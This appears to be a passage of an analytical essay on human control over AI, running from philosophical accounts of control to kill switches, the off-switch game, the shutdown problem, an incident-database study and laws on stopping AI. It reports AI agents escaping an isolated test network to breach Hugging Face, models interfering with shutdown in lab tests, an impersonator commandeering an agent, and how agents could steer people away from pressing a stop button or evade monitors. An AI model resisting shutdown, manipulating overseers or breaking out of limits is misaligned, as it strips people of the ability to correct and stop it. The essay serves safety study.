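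Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. The tracking condition gets its appeal from theories of responsibility, which philosophers developed to explain why, for example, an addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons like anyone else, wanting a high and believing that the drug will provide it, but can't act on the good reasons to stop. If tracking is to explain control in the same way, it must also be about good reasons.

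This argument applies to thermostats. Umbrello (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, proposed that the behaviour of a smart climate control system should vary with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp would replace "reasoning" with "reasons", because people reason badly. The owner's reasoning that morning left out her colleague, whose condition was still a reason to warm the room. A thermostat that followed her reasoning exactly would have failed to track that reason.

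If Veluwenkamp is right, we may not be able to use tracking to work out whom to blame. Classical utilitarians, among others, think that a good moral reason for one person is a good reason for everybody in the same circumstances. The colleague's condition would then be as much a reason for the thermostat's designer as for the owner, so we couldn't work out which of them was responsible from the thermostat's failure to respond to it. Veluwenkamp finds it most plausible to let tracing alone determine responsibility. The thermostat can then fail the tracking condition while the colleague's illness still traces back to the owner, who knew what her thermostat did and could have known that others might blame her for it.

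However, a system that tracked only good reasons might not leave its user much control. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Yet it seems sensible for a car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. One difference may be that the car would crush the flowers itself, whereas the gambler would still have to lose the money after the car dropped him off.

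The same problem could arise in the office. A thermostat that kept the room at 66°F because this was better for the owner's health would be tracking a good reason. She could still complain that she no longer controlled the temperature in her own office.

### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski's main point is that good reasons often don't identify one best option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

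Suppose a second visitor has a condition that heat makes worse, and no temperature suits both visitors. Even after careful thought, we may not find that either visitor has the stronger reason. If neither does, there is no right answer for the thermostat to track.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose that systems should rank reasons by how directly they influence what the system does. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her self-driving car, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over, because her wish to drive conflicts with her more distant reason to get home safely. This works well as long as everyone agrees that safety comes first.

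Kozlovski objects that ranking reasons in harder cases would require a common unit of measurement, which may not exist. A designer could invent a score for each visitor's illness and use it to calculate which of them should suffer. The calculation would look precise, but the designer would have made the choice by inventing the score.

So a system may leave someone's objection unmet without having ignored it. Whichever visitor ends up uncomfortable still has a good reason for their preference, and no better reason outweighed it. Somebody still has to choose, and Kozlovski discusses two ways to do so. People can adopt a more precise standard, such as the risk of a hospital admission. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves the question of how AI systems could use either method to later research.

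It also matters whether the person in charge can explain the choice. Kozlovski describes a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to one of two patients when the reasons favour neither. Knowing only that the chosen patient is younger wouldn't let her justify the decision to the other patient, who has different points in their favour. She would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. Similarly, the owner of a thermostat with a hidden scoring system couldn't explain its choice to either of two visitors.

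### Control gaps

One can also connect control with morality through risk. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) introduced the idea of a *control gap*, and *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) applied it to organisations as well as machines. A machine has a control gap if its actual control over what it causes falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. It has to behave, to a sufficient degree, as if it understood morality, but it doesn't have to understand it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a gap exists exactly when the machine exposes people to a morally unacceptable risk.

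They explain this by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A sober driver may have an accident because the sun is in her eyes. If she wasn't negligent or reckless, she has no control gap, however terrible the accident, because the risk she imposed was acceptable. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of driver, and may be lower for machines than for people.

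A control gap belongs to the machine rather than to its owner. Wood asks whether the owner controls the thermostat, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask whether the thermostat controls the temperature well enough for the people in the room. The owner could control the thermostat even if it doesn't control the temperature well enough for them. Applying the idea to a thermostat stretches it a little, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mainly have in mind machines that make decisions, such as self-driving cars.

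They list four ways to close a control gap. One is to make the machine a moral agent, which would be hard to do with a thermostat. Another is to give people meaningful control over it, for instance with a dial that anybody in the room can turn. Engineers can also make the machine less dangerous, for instance by never letting the room fall below 68°F, however warmly the owner is dressed. That minimum would protect even a visitor who was too polite to object. Finally, rules can change how people use the machine, for instance by requiring the owner to ask visitors about their needs when she arranges a meeting.

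The answer depends on which risks are acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a blameless accident falls within the acceptable range, but this doesn't help much when people disagree about blame. To decide whether the owner is blameless, we would first have to know whether she exposed her colleague to too much risk.

Scanlon's account of reasonable objections could provide a test. A risk would be acceptable if the people exposed to it couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Objections would then help determine how much risk a machine may impose, and therefore whether it has a control gap.

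### Which objections are reasonable

Scanlon's test compares burdens. Suppose the colleague has asthma, and an hour in the cold office gives him a one in ten chance of an attack that would keep him in bed for three days. The owner could prevent this by changing the setting in the morning, but would then be a little too warm for an hour. The colleague's risk is much worse than that, so his objection is reasonable. It would still be reasonable if twenty people in the office would each be slightly too warm, because small complaints don't add up on Scanlon's account.

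Now suppose that the colleague visits twice a year and demands that the owner keep her office at 78°F every working day in case he drops in. This would protect him on unannounced visits, but she would be uncomfortable for more than 200 days a year. Although his asthma is just as bad as before, he is asking for much more, and he could get nearly the same protection by phoning ahead. A phone call is a much lighter burden than the one he wants to put on her, so his objection is not reasonable.

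If the owner can warm the room for visitors she expects, the thermostat may have no control gap, and she is at fault if she forgets, as Wood says. But people do forget, and if she forgets one visit in twenty, the chance of an attack is 1 in 200 per visit. A colleague who visited ten times a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one attack each year. He could reasonably object to a design that relied on her memory if a minimum temperature would protect him with little burden on her.

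The answer also depends on where the thermostat is. Ill people arrive at a clinic's waiting room without warning all day, and it would be unreasonable to expect them all to phone ahead about the temperature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more readily to a person's distress than one in a commercial setting.

### Whether this gives wrongdoers an excuse

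The main argument against defining control partly in terms of reasonable objections is that it makes control a moral question instead of a factual one. An engineer should be able to find out whether the owner controls her thermostat by testing it, without first deciding what the owner owes her colleagues.

Treating a reasonable objection as proof that a system isn't under control also seems to give wrongdoers an excuse. Suppose the owner hates her colleague, so she dresses warmly and keeps the thermostat low until he falls ill. His objection is very reasonable because she is harming him. On this view, she can therefore truthfully say that the thermostat was out of control, and people don't usually blame someone for what they can't control.

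The problem arises for people who include justifying oneself to others in the definition of control. Wood avoids it because he can say that she controls the thermostat and uses it cruelly. People who treat objections only as evidence of what the controller intends also avoid it, because everything went as she intended.

Their best reply comes from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who argue that a machine can't create a situation where blame is appropriate but nobody is to blame. If blame is appropriate, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So either nobody deserves blame, as in a pure accident, or somebody does, if only indirectly, like the driver who chose to get drunk. Some writers worry that companies could escape blame by using machines to do wrong, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who tries this is to blame for trying. The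 owner is likewise to blame for what she arranged that morning, regardless of who controlled the thermostat at noon.

On their view, saying that a machine wasn't properly under control is closer to an accusation than an excuse. The people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to prevent control gaps, so a gap means somebody has failed in that duty. British law treats dogs in a similar way. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a dog is "dangerously out of control" if there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that it will injure someone, whether or not it does. The owner of such a dog commits an offence, so an owner who told the court that their dog had been dangerously out of control would be admitting to the crime.

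This answers the worry about excuses, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about mixing facts with morals. Some mixing is harmless. People usefully call bridges safe, even though an engineer can estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse in the next hundred years but not how likely is too likely. But people already use "control" to mean the power to make something do what they want. An investigator who wants to know who made the office cold needs that sense of the word, while a visitor who wants to know whether he will be all right in there needs different information.

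The two questions are clearer when kept apart. The owner controls the thermostat, as Wood says, and the way she uses it exposes her colleague to a risk he can reasonably reject. She therefore can't escape blame by saying that she had no control over it, but she also can't honestly tell her colleague that her control means he needn't worry.

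## AI agents: switches that must be obeyed and that many parties hold

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser and little supervision. The thermostat sits in one office and does nothing to stop its owner from changing the setting. An agent can differ in both respects. The model, the program and the tools often run on different companies' computers, and the agent will usually get more of its task done if nobody switches it off.

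Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how awkward stopping such systems can be. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable AI model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

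The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

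Whatever the merits of the government's reasons, the stop was too broad for its purpose. The order concerned foreign nationals, but the only way to comply was to block Americans too. The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX had a similar fault, since they disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

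In July, a company stopped a group of AI agents without knowing whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could break into computers and had deliberately reduced their usual safeguards. Perez, drawing on later investigations, describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

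Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two companies made contact.

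OpenAI presumably could have ended its own test at any time. If so, the sufficiency claim implies that it controlled the agents all weekend, which is no more plausible than saying Knight Capital controlled its router. Hugging Face couldn't end the test, but it could remove the agents from its own systems without first diagnosing the problem.

The intrusion is also a warning about advance limits, because OpenAI had set one by running the test on an isolated network. The commander's drone stays in its valley because its program doesn't search for a way out, but an agent built to solve problems may treat a barrier as another problem to solve. Advance limits give people control over such an agent only if the limits would withstand its attempts to get round them.

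### The off-switch game

It would help if agents had no reason to resist people who try to stop them. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with a simple model, the *off-switch game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it goes ahead. The robot aims to give the person what they want, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose an agent is tidying its owner's files and proposes to delete some that look like duplicates. The probability that they are duplicates is 0.9, in which case deleting them is worth +10 to the owner. Otherwise, deleting them is worth −20. Switching the agent off is worth 0.

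- If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- If it waits for an owner who always judges rightly, the value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is better by 2, the expected loss that the owner prevents. The agent needs no separate rule to respect the switch. It leaves the decision to the owner because it is unsure and the owner knows better.

Real owners make mistakes, and one who judges wrongly with probability *q* blocks a share *q* of the useful deletions and lets through the same share of the harmful ones. The value of waiting is then 9(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 9 − 11*q*, which is more than 7 only if *q* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

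The margin also depends on how sure the agent is:

| Probability that the deletion is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The more certain the agent is that it is right, the less often its owner can be wrong before the agent does better by ignoring the owner. If the owner could be wrong only 0.1% of the time, hardly anyone would qualify.

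The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes the owner makes. Most of the loss in the formula comes from blocking useful deletions. A nervous owner who catches every harmful deletion but also blocks a quarter of the useful ones makes waiting worth 6.75, less than the 7 from acting at once. A careless owner who approves everything without looking makes waiting worth 7, the same as acting at once. In this example, the agent therefore has more reason to ignore the nervous owner. If the harm from a wrong deletion were 80 instead of 20, acting at once would be worth only 1, and the agent would do much better to wait for the nervous owner.

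Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that an agent of this kind may also ignore instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about what the person values. This is the more serious weakness because the agent uses its own estimates to decide whether to wait. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%, it will wait only for an owner who errs less than 2% of the time. With an owner who errs 10% of the time, it would act at once, even though acting is really worth 7 and waiting 7.9. In this model, the agent may therefore disregard the off switch when it is wrong about the danger, which is when people need the switch most.

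### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes a more general difficulty, the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. The first two requirements are easy to meet if the agent doesn't have to be useful. Thornley proved that agents satisfying some fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Perez explains that some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive.

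Suppose a delivery company's agent gets a point for every parcel it routes. It would make 100 points in a full day but only 50 if somebody switched it off at noon, so it scores higher if nobody presses the button. Its designers could give it extra points for being switched off, but 40 would bring its total to only 90, and it would still do better to avoid the button. If they gave it 60, it would reach 110 and do better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

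With exactly 50 extra points, it has nothing to gain either way. This is the idea behind *utility indifference*, one of the earliest proposals. But Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent may also have no incentive to keep the shutdown equipment working or to make sure the person at the button is well informed. They reviewed several other methods and found none that made an agent accept correction in every plausible test case.

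Vincent Conitzer also suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off, and preventing it from achieving that goal. A weak agent would settle for its secondary goal of doing useful work, while one capable enough to escape its restraints would shut itself down. Perez objects that this protects people only if the developers then stop building stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee.

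Agents that learn by trial and error raise a further problem because they can learn from being interrupted. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, give the example of a robot that people have had to bring in from the rain. It may learn to avoid going outside, even when its job is there. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that only some learning methods can avoid this effect.

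In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though Perez notes that the tests were artificial and can't show how common this is.

### Why obedience isn't enough

An agent that always obeys its shut-down button can still avoid being shut down by influencing whether anyone presses it. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to maximise how long people talk to it. It might ignore a user who tells it to stop, or it might always obey that instruction but steer the conversation so that the user never gives it. In the second case, the button works, in the sense that the chatbot stops whenever somebody uses it. The sufficiency claim therefore implies that the user controls the chatbot, although it would be more natural to say that the chatbot controls the user.

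Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter standard, *shutdown instructability*, with three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks the agent to shut down, it does, and so do any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, it would be better than letting the agent continue. The agent must act in a way that ensures this.
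- **Caution:** shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral starting point.

The third condition deals with agents that make themselves indispensable. Suppose a hospital hands its staff rotas to an agent and dismisses its human planners. The agent does the job badly, so keeping it is worth −5 to the hospital, but stopping it would leave the wards without rotas, which is worth −20. A vigilant manager would therefore never order the agent to stop, even if it would obey perfectly, although the hospital was better off before it had the agent.

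An agent that meets all three conditions can't do harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the result is never worse than stopping, which by the third condition is no worse than neutral.

Carey and Everitt in effect set stricter criteria for control, since vigilance requires knowledge and caution requires a safe state to stop in. They also treat control as a relationship between an agent and a particular person, so the same agent could be under one user's control and not another's. Their standard still allows some kinds of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still be right to leave it on.

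The standard also requires constant supervision, which they concede may be impractical. The agents in OpenAI's test exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, a supervisor would need over 190 hours to read them all.

An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator's powers. Unlike an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press, an agent's stop control has to check who is using it, or an attacker can use it against the owner.

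### Where to stop an agent

These problems would matter little if the stop didn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez points out that an AI model only produces output. Ordinary software then carries out the model's requests, such as sending an email. Whatever the model produces, people can stop that software by ordinary means, such as cancelling a password.

The difficulty is that there are many places to intervene. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator has a simple one and a chemical plant needs a sequence. A railway needs a networked stop, because a train that halts when a passenger pulls the alarm affects the trains behind it, so drivers, signals and controllers have to coordinate. With AI agents the power to stop is distributed, and no single party may be able to halt the whole. Perez lists six places where somebody could step in:

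| Where to intervene | Who usually can | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Its developer | Other software may still carry out instructions the model has already given |
| The agent's connections to tools | The firm using the agent | The agent's program may try another tool |
| The server running that program | The firm or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
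| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The computer chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export rules govern who gets the chips, not what runs on them |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | A sudden cut may destroy the records that show what happened |

Nothing on the list recalls an email or a payment that has already gone through.

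Companies have begun to sell finer controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Anthropic lacked this kind of selectivity in June. But a company can block only the credentials it manages, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used some that belonged to other people.

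### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to examine what happens in practice. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. Perez set the rules beforehand and settled the hardest disagreements himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

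In 972 of these, about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies that chose to withdraw or suspend a system, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Someone could have used an existing stop in 340 of the 972 cases. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but something was missing. Perez asked whether it was the technology or the legal authority to use technology that already existed:

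| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and turning it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of deciding whether to. The pattern is reversed for systems that act by themselves over many steps, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, half of them involving vehicles.

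Of the more autonomous systems, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of systems that only produced an output. Perez doesn't know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The database records things that went wrong and became public, so it will miss many uneventful stops and can't show how often stops succeed. The snapshot dates from May 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and contains only two cases in which Perez thinks a system resisted being stopped.

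The definition of a stop also seems difficult to apply. In the database, the Tempe crash, the 737 MAX and Robodebt all count as stopped, because Uber suspended its tests, regulators grounded the aircraft and a court set aside a debt. Each of these stops came after most of the harm. But the case of a security robot that knocked into a small child at a shopping mall does not count as stopped, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The reason given is that the harm was already complete.

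Using two language models to classify the incidents made it possible to cover so many, but the models often disagreed. They gave the same answer about what stopped a system in 80% of cases, and about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification of five. There is no figure for how well they agreed on whether authority or technology was missing. The result on that question also depends on treating harmful content on online platforms as a legal failure, although nobody has a reliable technical way to screen out such content in advance.

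The contrast between physical and other harms is probably too large to come from these errors alone. But we can learn little from Perez's finding that no incident was impossible to stop, because he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding duty or power to stop anything. The seven come from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Of these, only three cover stopping a system while it runs. The others let authorities or companies take steps such as suspending a service or cancelling a licence to use it.

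The best-known provision is the AI Act's "stop" button for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 14(4)(e)). The Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The supplier must build the button into the system, and the organisation using the system assigns people to oversee it. That organisation must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it relies largely on the supplier's instructions to recognise one. No public authority has the power to press the button.

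The Act can move the duty away from the people best able to carry it out. A bank that puts its own name on a high-risk system can take over the supplier's legal duties, even though the company that built the system may still be running the model behind it. That company must then give the bank information and technical help in meeting the Act's requirements, but the Act doesn't specify what the company must do when somebody needs to stop the system.

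A separate provision lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea goes further by letting the head of any central government agency request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in practice, because so many agencies hold it and none is in charge.

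The United States has no such law. The June order relied on export controls, which Congress designed for another purpose. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these measures after a serious incident. By early October the bill had only been referred to a subcommittee.

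The bill's range of measures would make a coarse stop like the one in June less likely. The bill would also make developers preserve a stopped model and its records, which investigators would need. But it doesn't cover the chips or the power supply, and doesn't specify the order of the measures. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

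Perez wants the law to require everyone who can stop part of an agent to keep that ability and to agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. Emergency orders would have to give reasons, expire after a short time and state what must happen before the system can restart. Such rules would have helped Anthropic in June, when it could learn how to get its models back only by negotiating with the government.

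### When a last resort may be unusable

The case for keeping even an imperfect way to stop a system is that other safeguards will sometimes fail. Nobody can test a system in every situation, and OpenAI's isolated network shows that limits set in advance can fail. Perez considers failure normal in systems this complicated, and concludes that people will have to stop some of them however carefully the industry paces its work, perhaps before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

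Arnold and Scheutz object that a red button is meant for use after a system has already gone wrong, and ask how much damage the system would do before anyone pressed it. They would rather test an agent continually in simulated situations that it can't recognize as tests. But they accept a button as one backup among several, so they object more to relying on a button than to having one.

A stronger objection is that the button may not be usable at all. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with British foreign-policy officials, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

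- It acts too fast for people to react.
- Nobody notices its power or its harmful effects until late.
- It has no single point of failure, which engineers usually count as a virtue.
- Other valuable things depend on it.
- It can defend itself, for example with propaganda or legal protection.
- It copies itself or grows.

Dependence on a system can make a shut-down button less useful even if the system doesn't resist. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, its customers could still use its older ones. In one of Perez's scenarios, people have no such alternative. An agent that manages a country's electricity diverts power from the plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. The essay adds that anyone whose livelihood depends on a system has a reason to oppose switching it off, so people may not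 agree to stop it even when they can.

How quickly a system can be stopped depends partly on how quickly someone notices the problem. According to Axios, OpenAI changed its procedure after the July intrusion so that a monitoring system now alerts staff, who are to pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough in July, but a company losing money at Knight Capital's average rate would lose over $300 million in 30 minutes.

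The monitors also miss things. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks it had designed. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. A stop that depends on such a monitor will often come late or not at all.

Delay matters more when a system can spread. Suppose that copies of a harmful program double every day and that security teams can remove 1,000 a day. If the teams start when there are 900 copies, 800 remain after the first day and none after the fourth. If they start about seven hours later, when there are 1,100, there are 1,200 after the first day, 1,400 after the second and 1,800 after the third, and the teams never catch up.

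None of this makes failure inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that capable systems do not necessarily resist intervention, and that people might still be able to recover from a disaster nobody managed to interrupt. The six properties also come in degrees, and people can often reduce them. For example, a hospital can keep a few planners who know how to write a rota by hand. The properties are still reasons not to assume that a stop will be available when it is needed, and to maintain it while the system is still behaving well.

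In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, suggested AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence. The chips would stop if nobody renewed the licence, so nobody would need to press a button in time. This could help against systems that are fast or hard to find, provided the licensing mechanism could withstand attempts to defeat it and every country with access to such chips adopted it. But it would make dependence on AI more dangerous, because a clerical error that let a licence lapse would stop the hospital's rotas.
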